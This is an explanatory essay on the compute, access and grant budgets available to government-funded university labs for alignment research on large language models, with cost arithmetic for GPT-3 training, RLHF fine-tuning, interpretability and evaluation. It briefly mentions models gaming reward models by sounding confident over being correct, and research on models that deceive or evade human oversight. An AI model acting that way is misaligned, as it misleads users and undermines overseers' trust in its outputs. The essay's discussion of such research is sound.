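# Compute limits in government-funded universities and alignment research on large language models

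## Alignment research, computing power and public grants

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Since 2019 much of it has centred on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Training the largest of these takes more compute (processing power, which the field measures in operations, chip-hours or money) than an ordinary university grant will buy. In the United States such grants come mainly from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the chief federal funder of academic computer science. AI companies and donor-funded non-profits now do a growing share of alignment research, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. A common explanation is that university labs could not afford the machines. Whether this is right has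 some practical importance, because governments have begun to buy shared computers for researchers, and these help only labs that lack computing power.

### Language models

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its one task is to estimate which token comes next. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, an announcement from the French public research agency, compares this to the predictive keyboard on a phone. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a text of T tokens as a product, which comes out in full as

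p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To produce text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs again.

A neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units, produces the probabilities. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together are the trained model. A model with 175 billion parameters has roughly that many weights. During training, the network predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This process repeats an enormous number of times.

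Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, producing a "base model" that has learned grammar, facts and styles but is not trained for a particular task. For today's leading models, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Fine-tuning comes afterwards and costs far less. It continues the training on a narrower set of examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, which changes the model's weights and behaviour. People can also steer a model without changing its weights by putting instructions or a few worked examples into the text it receives. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that this worked much better in larger models.

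An outside lab can access a trained model in two ways. If it has the weights on its own disk, it can read and alter any number inside the model as it runs, fine-tune the model by any method, and run the identical version again years later. With API access, it sends text over the internet to the company's computers and receives text back. This lets the lab test how a model answers ten thousand questions, but not examine what happened inside the model as it produced the answers. Some APIs allow more. The one that OpenAI (2020) launched also let customers adjust a model on their own examples or on human feedback, though on OpenAI's machines and under its rules.

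Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but using the model still requires compute. At two bytes per weight, a model with 175 billion weights takes up 350 gigabytes, more than any single GPU of the early 2020s could hold. A model with 1.5 billion weights takes up 3 gigabytes and runs on a good home computer.

### Two kinds of alignment research

A language model can predict text well and still answer badly. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop at which one participant pointed out that some language models treat all symbols alike in training, so a misplaced preposition counts as much as a wrong number. A human reader minds far more if the text misstates somebody's age. Alignment researchers try to narrow such gaps, or at least to find them.

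One way is to train the model on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. Researchers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r, chosen so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the interest for alignment researchers is in how this goes wrong. A model can learn to produce what graders like, such as a confident tone, instead of the correct answers they wanted. To run experiments of this kind, researchers must be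 able to change the model's weights. They also need compute to generate and score a great deal of text, though this takes much less compute than pretraining does.

The other example is interpretability, which means looking inside a model to see how it reaches an answer. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, which a researcher with the weights can record. The researcher then runs the same sentence about the Colosseum and copies the numbers from one layer of that run into the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the copied numbers carried the location. Repeating this layer by layer can show where the model looks up a fact, and in principle where it represents something more worrying, such as the difference between what it computes to be true and what it writes. A text-only API returns none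 of these numbers, but the experiment can need very little compute if the model is small.

How little alignment research universities did depends a good deal on how alignment is defined. University researchers have long studied bias, toxic output and robustness in language models. Much of that work counts as alignment research under a broad definition, but most of it does not if alignment means only keeping very capable systems under human control.

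### How public money reaches a lab

A professor who wants federal money writes a proposal describing what the lab will study, how, with whom and at what cost. The agency sends it to other scientists for peer review. At the NSF, reviewers judge the work's intellectual merit and its wider benefits to society, and a programme officer considers their advice and recommends whether to fund it. The NSF aims to decide within about six months. If it approves the proposal, the money goes to the university, which charges a percentage for buildings and administration (indirect costs). The rest pays mainly for people, especially PhD students, and for some equipment. Within a fixed budget, buying a GPU server leaves less money for students' salaries.

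Researchers usually have to apply for time on a large shared computer separately from their grant, through whoever runs the machine. The award, called an allocation, is a fixed amount of use, often measured in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). A lab can therefore win a grant and still lack the computer time to carry out the research. Some labs also get cloud credits, prepaid or donated, to spend on a commercial company's computing services. The newest American source, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), offers shared compute, data and models together.

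France made an unusually large allocation of computing time to BigScience, the open collaboration that produced the BLOOM language model. Le Scao and colleagues report that BigScience started after the French computing agency GENCI awarded it time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) values the award at about €3 million.

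### From GPT-2 to the first open models of GPT-3's size

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company feared misuse of the full model, such as large-scale fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes, including Cornell and the University of Texas at Austin, used the unreleased full model to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reports that OpenAI released the full weights on 5 November. Any lab with one decent GPU could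 then study the full model.

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Pretraining it took several thousand petaflop/s-days of compute, roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-2, which took tens. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second sustained for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), so GPT-3 took a few times 10^23 FLOP.

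This time OpenAI released no weights. In June 2020 it opened an API instead, at first to a limited group of testers. It said that sales would pay for research, that it could cut off abusers, and that the models were so large and expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used the weights anyway. The last argument, which bears directly on universities, was self-serving but largely true. OpenAI also set up an access programme for academics. By September 2020 the programme had tens of thousands of applicants for a very limited number of places, and OpenAI was giving priority to research on fairness and representation.

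At the October 2020 workshop, one participant proposed giving academia more computing resources so that its research could inform how companies deploy large language models. Others guessed that developers might have only six to nine months before rivals reproduced their results. Openly available models took much longer. The first open counterpart to GPT-3 at its full size came from another company in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. The volunteer group EleutherAI had released a smaller model, with 20 billion parameters.

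Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained in *OPT* that models behind APIs were hard to study because outsiders could not see the weights. Meta made the smaller OPT models free to download and offered the largest, OPT-175B, to researchers on request. A lab still needed 16 data-centre GPUs to run OPT-175B, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). By late July, over 4,500 people and institutions had requested it, and Meta had approved 668, including about 300 universities.

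BLOOM followed on 12 July 2022, with 176 billion parameters and weights that anyone could download after accepting a licence. Its final training run used part of Jean Zay for 117 days. BLOOM shows that public funding could pay for pretraining on this scale, at least in France. But the project involved more than a thousand researchers from over 250 institutions, far more than a grant-funded group of one professor and four students.

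Outside labs now wait much less time for open-weight models that match the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

### Three explanations and the binding constraint

One explanation for why government-funded labs did not do more alignment research on these models is that they lacked compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) links academia's shrinking role in large-model research to the gap in computing resources between universities and leading companies. This gap includes staff as well as chips, because large clusters need dedicated engineers and universities seldom employ them. Such engineers deal with problems like the hardware failures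 that forced Zhang and colleagues to restart the OPT run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Besiroglu and colleagues also allow that academics often want to study questions that need less computing, so preference may be part of the explanation.

Another explanation is that labs lacked access to the models. Meta AI argued in 2022 that without direct access, work on detecting and preventing harm was limited to the few organisations rich enough to have large language models. Meta was promoting its own release at the time, but its argument holds for research that requires the weights.

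Another possible explanation is that academics and funders did not want the topic. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". According to the article, which gives no figures, federal agencies also have limited interest in it. Reluctant professors would not have written proposals, whereas reluctant agencies would have received proposals and rejected them.

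An experiment needs machine time, a model with the right kind of access, a researcher who wants to do it and somebody to pay, and it can't happen if any of these is missing. Economists call a shortage the binding constraint if relieving it alone would let the work happen. A lab may be short of GPUs even though a different shortage is stopping its work.

A PhD student who wanted to look inside GPT-3 in 2021 needed both the weights, which OpenAI held, and a machine big enough to run them. Because getting only one would have helped little, someone who saw just one remedy tried might wrongly conclude that it had never mattered. GPT-2's weights, by contrast, have been free since November 2019, and the model runs on ordinary hardware. If few labs have studied its internals, reluctance seems a better explanation than lack of compute or access.

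Researchers' apparent lack of interest in studying small models may partly reflect a lack of compute. Some of the behaviour that interested alignment researchers, such as picking up a task from a few examples, was weak in GPT-2 and strong in GPT-3. Researchers might reasonably have passed over the small model because they could learn little from it about the large one. People also tend not to write proposals for experiments they expect to be unable to run, so an agency could receive few applications for alignment grants even if researchers wanted to do the work.

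The open models of 2022 should help separate these explanations, since they removed most of the access problem. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) provides some early evidence. It listed eleven kinds of research that applicants had in mind, from protein design to quantum physics. The closest to alignment was interpretability, but that entry concerned "other modalities" (such as images or sound) studied through a language interface, and apparently not the inside of the language model itself. Bias in survey interviews and the moderation of online platforms count as alignment only under a broad definition. This evidence is weak because the company selected these examples from thousands of requests. Later evidence is confounded because alignment was becoming fashionable in computer science departments during the same years that model weights became easy to get.

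## What experiments on large language models cost

A university lab could have afforded some experiments on large language models but not others. Pretraining GPT-3 in 2020 cost millions of dollars, but recording what happens inside an existing model can cost less than a textbook. Both figures come from simple arithmetic.

### From parameters and tokens to operations

For every token that passes through a model, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. This is the forward pass, and anyone who merely uses a model pays for nothing else. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how a small change to each weight would change the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the training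 compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls this the common approximation. Brown and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, with 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The formula leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, but attention typically adds less than 10% in models like these.

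### GPU-hours and dollars

Chip makers advertise a peak speed that training never reaches, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful arithmetic. With the peak speed in operations per second,

GPU-hours = C / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs with a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second). *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) published OpenAI's measurements, which show that each chip ran at 24.6 teraFLOP/s, or 20% of its peak. The run used 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million GPU-hours.

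OpenAI did not publish what it paid to train GPT-3, so outsiders have estimated the cost from rental prices. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Chuan Li estimated $4.6 million, using the lowest price Li could find in June 2020, which was $1.50 per V100-hour with a three-year commitment. Li worked for the cloud company that charged this price. The estimate has circulated widely, but it is slightly low because Li assumed 28 teraFLOP/s per chip. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) give Google's price for the same chip as $2.48 per hour. They also calculated a cost of only $1.65 million on Google's own chips, assuming these ran at full advertised speed without a pause, but thought $4.6 million was more realistic.

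By 2022 the standard chip was Nvidia's A100, with a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) estimates that 1,024 A100s would train GPT-3 in 34 days at 140 teraFLOP/s each. To save memory, the software discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed, which raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The useful speed is therefore three quarters of 140, or 105 teraFLOP/s.

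The last row of the table gives the cost of the same run in 2026 on the H100, the A100's successor. The peak speed comes from *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) and the hourly price from *LongCapHarness* (2026). The utilisation is 40%, which *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats as typical.

| Chip and year | Peak (teraFLOP/s) | Utilisation | GPU-hours for GPT-3 | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
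|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2020 | 125 | 20% | 3,550,000 | $1.50 to $2.48 | $5.3 to $8.8 million |
| A100, 2022 | 312 | 34% | 836,000 | $2.94 | $2.5 million |
| H100, 2026 | 989 | 40% | 220,000 | $3.85 | $0.85 million |

Balancing model size and training text better lowers the cost further. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, and that about 20 tokens per parameter works better. Venigalla and Li used this result in *Mosaic LLMs* to design a model with 30 billion parameters, to be trained on 610 billion tokens, which needs 65% less compute than GPT-3. They estimated that it would cost about $450,000 and predicted that it would match GPT-3's quality. Their company, MosaicML, sold training services and had not yet finished training the model. Under the 20-token rule, compute grows with the square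 of the model's size, so a model ten times larger costs a hundred times as much to train.

Each of these sums covers only one successful run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. They also put research staff, including their shares in the company, at 29% to 49% of the development cost of four large models. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI discovered after training GPT-3 that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, but they decided that retraining was infeasible because of the cost.

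A lab can't make up for a small machine by running it for longer. On a server with eight A100s, 836,000 GPU-hours would take about twelve years, even if the model fitted into the server's memory. ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) reports a training time of 1.75 days for a model of the same size on 12,288 GPUs.

### Pretraining small models for comparison

Alignment researchers need to pretrain a model to learn how its training text affects its behaviour. Ngo and others (2021), for example, removed documents that a language model associated with a set of harmful phrases, then trained a new model on the rest. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) summarise the result in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, saying that the new model wrote less harmful text but predicted language slightly worse. A fair test of this kind requires two pretraining runs, one with the filter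 and one without.

Small models make it affordable to compare pretraining on filtered and unfiltered data. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* estimates that pretraining a model with 4 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens costs $26,000, so training both versions would cost about $52,000.

Other studies measure how a behaviour changes as models grow, which requires models of several sizes. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes on the same amount of text. The six smallest, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, took about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP altogether. At the table's 2022 speed and price they would cost about $166,000, and at its 2026 values about $58,000. The largest model took nearly 15 times as much compute as those six combined. A lab could therefore afford to train most of the series but not the largest model, which is often the interesting one.

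### Fine-tuning on human preferences

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstration answers written by people, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning the full-size model on the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days. The reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for pretraining.

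Sixty petaflop/s-days is 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP. At 105 useful teraFLOP/s, that takes about 13,700 A100-hours, which cost around $40,000 at the 2022 price. The fine-tuning on demonstrations costs a little over $3,000. The $40,000 is probably too low because the model has to generate new answers one token at a time during reinforcement learning. Chips do this less efficiently than ordinary training because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. At a third of the assumed speed, the cost would be $120,000, and trial runs would add to it.

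This modest outlay produced a large change in behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on human feedback made the model more helpful to OpenAI's customers than making it a hundred times bigger did.

Experiments on smaller models cost far less. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 730 A100-hours for reinforcement learning on 100,000 samples, or roughly $2,100 at the 2022 price. Its alternative methods, which learn from a fixed set of rated answers without generating new ones, took 65 hours, or about $190. The reinforcement-learning software was not fully optimised, so the true difference may be smaller. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), which studies a method for getting a model to choose its better answers, used about 270 A100-hours in total, not counting preliminary tests and failed runs. The saved model is 1.1 gigabytes, or about half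 a billion parameters at two bytes per weight.

### Memory and linked machines

The compute for InstructGPT would have come to two weeks on 40 A100s. Two weeks on one A100 at a time, spread over a year and a half, would not have worked, because a single GPU cannot hold the model. Fine-tuning takes far more memory than storing the weights does. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a method for dividing this memory among GPUs, counts what the computer must keep for each parameter under the usual arrangement:

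- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction in which to adjust it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the training algorithm uses to set the size of each adjustment

That makes 16 bytes. For GPT-3,

175 billion × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes

and 2,800 gigabytes fill 35 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. Such GPUs usually come eight to a server, so the lab needs five servers. Thirty-five is also a minimum. The computer must store the intermediate results of each calculation as well, and for GPT-2, with only 1.5 billion parameters, these can take up 60 gigabytes unless the software discards and recomputes them. Reinforcement learning needs room for more models too. Ouyang and colleagues kept the fine-tuned model from the previous stage as a reference, to stop the new one from drifting too far from it,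 and ran a reward model alongside. They chose a reward model with only 6 billion parameters, partly to save compute.

The servers also need fast links, because each GPU holds one slice of the model and needs numbers from the others many times per second. Training time depends heavily on how well the software organises this traffic. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training* compares two ways of training a model of GPT-3's size on 1,536 A100s, one of which takes 74 days and the other 23. The comparison comes from the developers of the faster method, but it gives an idea of how much time a lab with enough chips can lose if it lacks the engineers.

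*LoRA* (June 2021) introduced a kind of fine-tuning that needs less memory. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so the computer needs gradients and running averages only for the additions. On GPT-3 this cut memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. (The 16-byte rule gives more than 1.2 terabytes for full fine-tuning, presumably because some of the numbers were stored more compactly in this case.) The file that records the changes shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

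LoRA solved much of the memory problem for labs that had a large model's weights, but only OpenAI and its partners had the weights of GPT-3. A university with $40,000 and 40 linked GPUs could not have repeated the InstructGPT experiment in 2021, except as far as OpenAI let customers adjust models on its own machines. The university would also have lacked the prompts, most of which Ouyang and colleagues took from what OpenAI's customers had typed into the API.

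### Paying people for labels

About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers for InstructGPT. The training data contained about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings. For each ranking, a contractor ordered four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs to train the reward model.

Assuming that a demonstration takes ten minutes and a ranking takes five, the work adds up to about 4,900 hours. Brown and colleagues paid volunteers $12 for about an hour of judging news articles. At that rate the labels would cost $59,000, and at $25 an hour they would cost $123,000. The labor may therefore have cost more than the computing, and faster chips do not reduce wages.

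OpenAI also saved money by collecting only one contractor's label for most of the comparisons, although contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A researcher who wants to study that disagreement, and whose preferences a model ends up following, needs several labels for every comparison. Three rankings per prompt would more than double the bill. Human labour is the main expense in studying this question, which is central to alignment under most definitions.

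Fine-tuning a model of GPT-3's size costs between $100,000 and $250,000 for compute and labels combined, which a research grant could cover.

### Recording what happens inside

Interpretability needs mostly forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A common experiment is a probe, a small statistical model that tries to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers inside the large one. Suppose a researcher runs 100,000 statements of 100 tokens each through a model with 175 billion parameters. That takes

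2 × (1.75 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP

or about ten A100-hours at 100 teraFLOP/s. The arithmetic costs around $30. Training the probe itself costs next to nothing.

Copying numbers from one run into another, as in the Eiffel Tower example, multiplies the number of runs. A model of GPT-3's size has 96 layers, so a researcher who tries every layer at every token of a ten-token sentence makes 960 runs, which take about half a minute of A100 arithmetic. A thousand pairs of sentences would take about nine GPU-hours. Short sentences use chips inefficiently, so the real figure could be several times higher, though that would still be small.

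Memory again sets the minimum number of GPUs. The weights alone fill 350 gigabytes, so processing even a single sentence takes at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs at once. In practice this means renting a full server, which cost about $24 an hour in 2022. Disk space can also run out. Each layer of GPT-3 produces 12,288 numbers per token, so saving the output of all 96 layers for ten million tokens would take about 24 terabytes. Researchers can avoid this by saving the output of only one layer, or of only the last token in each statement.

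None of these obstacles arises with a small model. The GPT-2 experiments in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), which examined how well models learn from a handful of examples, needed only one GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory, for at most eight hours per model. Those experiments measured the models' answers, but recording their internal activations would have needed little more memory or time.

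### Testing many models

Evaluation also uses only forward passes, and researchers can often run it through an API. The GPT-3 experiments in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* cost $2,826.73 in API fees.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang et al., 2022), a far larger study from Stanford University, tested 30 models on tasks that ranged from answering questions to detecting toxic comments. It measured bias, robustness and several other properties besides accuracy. The evaluation, known as HELM, comprised 4,939 runs and 12.2 billion tokens. Commercial APIs cost $38,001, and the open models used about 19,500 GPU-hours, which would be worth $29,000 to $57,000 at $1.50 to $2.94 an hour. The total is less than $100,000, which is a lot for one paper but only a few per cent of what it cost to pretrain GPT-3.

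Careful evaluation costs more than running a model through the questions once, because its score depends on how the questions are presented. On one test of common sense, Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% when Liang and colleagues presented each possible answer separately, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when they presented the answers together as in a multiple-choice exam. Researchers have to pay to run both versions to tell whether a model is unreliable or only does badly with an unfamiliar format.

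Liang and colleagues could not get access to every model just by paying for it. Only ten of the 30 models were open, 17 offered limited access, and three were closed, so testing those three depended on their owners' cooperation. Two of the closed models were among the most accurate in the study.

Evaluation has remained affordable as models have improved. *MedHELM* (2025), which tests models on medical tasks, estimates that evaluating nine models on 35 benchmarks cost at most $11,739. The models that reason at length before answering cost the most, at up to $1,806 each.

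### The moving frontier

The price of a GPT-3-sized run fell, but the largest runs grew much faster than chips improved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in November 2026 that the compute for training frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth means a doubling about every five months. There is little data for the later part of this trend, because companies have disclosed little about their closed models since early 2025.

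In 2022, Lohn and Musser predicted that costs would soon break the trend they studied, a doubling every 3.4 months. Growth did slow from that pace but remained very fast.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. On the table's assumptions for 2026, the run would take 350 million H100-hours, which would cost $1.35 billion to rent. xAI probably spent less, since Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as those based on the cost of owning the hardware.

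However, owning hardware requires the money up front. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used up $40 million worth of chips and energy, while the machines cost $800 million to buy. A company can spread that purchase over many models and millions of customers, but a university would need to share such a machine with many other users.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s could do the arithmetic of GPT-3's pretraining in about eight minutes. Demand from companies this large also affects the prices everyone else pays. GPU-hour prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so a fixed grant bought less computing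 than the year before.

### Which questions need a frontier model

Many alignment questions concern mechanisms that small models share with large ones. A lab can use a model with a few billion parameters or fewer to study how a reward model goes wrong, whether a probe detects what it is supposed to detect, or how filtering the training text changes behaviour. These experiments cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, or tens of thousands if they involve pretraining.

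Some behaviour changes with capability, so results from a small model can be misleading. In a test of social bias by Liang and colleagues, the three most accurate models leaned towards common social stereotypes when a question did not contain enough information to answer it, while all the other models leaned the other way. A study of only the weaker models would have got the direction of the bias wrong for the most accurate ones. In the same evaluation, every model that won clearly more than half of its comparisons with other models had at least 50 billion parameters. But size alone did not determine accuracy, since a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model trained to follow instructions ranked in the top three alongside one ten times larger.

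Studying deception or the evasion of human oversight probably requires a fairly capable model, since weaker models can't do either well. A lab can test whether a particular frontier model does these things with very little compute, provided it has access to the model. It needs a frontier company's budget only for experiments that vary how a frontier model is pretrained, for instance to see whether a different mix of text would have made it more honest.

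Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that by working on existing systems they do not directly face problems that would arise only with superhuman ones. They accept this because experiments on real models quickly show which methods work. University labs have a similar difficulty with large models that already exist. They can develop a method cheaply on a small model, but they need someone who has a large one to test whether the method still works there.

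## What a research grant could buy

In autumn 2019, a computer science professor could ask the NSF for up to $500,000 over three years for a "small" project. *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Core Programs*, that year's call for proposals, also offered medium awards of up to $1.2 million over four years and large ones of up to $3 million over five. The agency planned to make 400 to 600 awards from $280 million a year, an average of roughly $470,000 to $700,000 each.

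The large awards were little use to anyone studying language models, because the NSF accepted large proposals only in its computer and network systems division, and only every other year. Research on language models would normally go to the Robust Intelligence programme in a different division, where the limit was $1.2 million. In October 2021 the NSF raised the limit for small projects to $600,000 (Amla, Banerjee and Greenspan, 2021) but left the limit for medium projects at $1.2 million (NSF, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*).

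### A sample budget

The NSF considered small projects suitable for one or two investigators and at least one student or postdoctoral researcher. The table below divides $500,000 between a professor and two PhD students, one supported for three years and the other for two. The figures are round-number assumptions for about 2019, because pay and tuition vary widely between universities. The 55% indirect-cost rate is towards the low end of the 50% to 75% that Jerrold Grochow, a consultant on university computing, described in 2015 as typical of large research universities.

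| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Students' pay and benefits (five student-years at $38,000) | $190,000 |
| Professor's summer pay and benefits (one month a year at $15,000) | $45,000 |
| Travel and publication | $15,000 |
| Indirect costs (55% of the $250,000 above) | $137,500 |
| Tuition (five student-years at $16,000) | $80,000 |
| Left for compute | $32,500 |
| Total | $500,000 |

The professor gets summer pay because American universities usually pay faculty for nine months of the year. The table lists tuition below indirect costs because federal rules exempt tuition from those costs.

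Compute gets 6.5% of the grant, or about $32,500. An off-the-shelf server with eight Nvidia 1080 Ti gaming GPUs cost about $20,000 in 2019, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The lab could buy one and have $12,500 left for storage and repairs. Each GPU has 11 gigabytes of memory, so the server has 88. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to fine-tune GPT-2 but not a model with more than about 5 billion parameters. GPT-3's weights alone would have filled the GPU memory of four such servers.

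Fine-tuning GPT-3 with human feedback, as in the InstructGPT experiment, would have required at least $40,000 of rented compute at 2022 prices. Indirect costs would have raised the total to $62,000, about twice what the sample budget has left. The professor could have covered this by supporting the second student for one year instead of two, which would have saved $74,900 including tuition and indirect costs. If the compute had cost $120,000, the higher estimate, cutting the second student entirely would still have left the budget a few thousand dollars short, before paying anyone to label answers.

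Renting the chips to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020 would have cost at least $5.3 million, more than ten times the whole grant. GPT-2, released fifteen months before GPT-3, was far less expensive to train. Strubell and colleagues estimated that training the full model took between $13,000 and $43,000 of cloud time, so in 2019 the money left over in a small grant might have paid for the final training run of one of the best-known language models in the world.

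### Why labs bought hardware

Federal accounting rules made some kinds of compute more expensive than others. A university charges indirect costs as a percentage of a base called modified total direct costs. OMB's *Definitions* (2021), part of the grant rules issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget, includes salaries, supplies, services and travel in this base but excludes equipment. Equipment meant an item that would last more than a year and cost at least $5,000, or less if the university set a lower threshold. A university therefore added indirect costs to the price of a single $700 graphics card, which counted as a supply, but not to the price of a server.

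Universities generally treated cloud computing as a service. With an indirect-cost rate r, the charge to the grant was therefore

cloud time: price × (1 + r)

equipment: price

At a 55% overhead rate, a dollar of cloud time cost the grant $1.55, while equipment was exempt from overhead. The $32,500 left in the sample budget would buy a $32,500 machine or about $21,000 of cloud time.

In Grochow's example, a rack of servers cost about $100,000. Equivalent computing from Amazon cost about $90,000 a year, or $135,000 with indirect costs at 50%. Running the rack on campus cost the university about $130,000 a year, including maintenance, electricity and other expenses. The cloud was cheaper for the institution as a whole but more expensive for the researcher, who paid for little more than the computers when the rack was on campus. COGR, an association of research institutions, said that by 2015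 researchers were buying hardware priced above $5,000 to avoid the indirect-cost charge.

This mattered for alignment research because the two forms of compute suit different experiments. A server under a desk is good for months of steady work on small models. Fine-tuning a very large model takes dozens of linked GPUs for a couple of weeks, so it is better done on a rented cluster, for which the grant paid the surcharge.

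Not every university charged indirect costs on cloud computing. COGR's *Considerations around Cloud Computing* (2020) dates the first known university waiver to 2015 and notes that some funding announcements, including the NSF's, restricted indirect costs on cloud spending between 2018 and 2020. The University of Illinois' *Modified Total Direct Costs (MTDC)* explains that the university waived the charge on cloud services and its campus cluster, though federal rules did not require it to. UC San Diego also exempts cloud computing for funded research, on the grounds that researchers previously had a reason to buy more equipment than they needed. From 2020 the NSF also let applicants request cloud time separately through CloudBank, a service it funds. But the NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Core Programs* for that year counted the request towards the $500,000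 ceiling, so a lab that wanted $20,000 of cloud time could ask for only $480,000 in its ordinary budget.

Removing the surcharge would have raised the sample lab's cloud budget from $21,000 to $32,500. The increase would have been useful for fine-tuning small models, but the larger budget would still have covered less than 1% of the cost of pretraining GPT-3. COGR's presentation had the heading "A solution in search of a problem?" near the start, which suggests that university administrators were unsure how serious the problem was.

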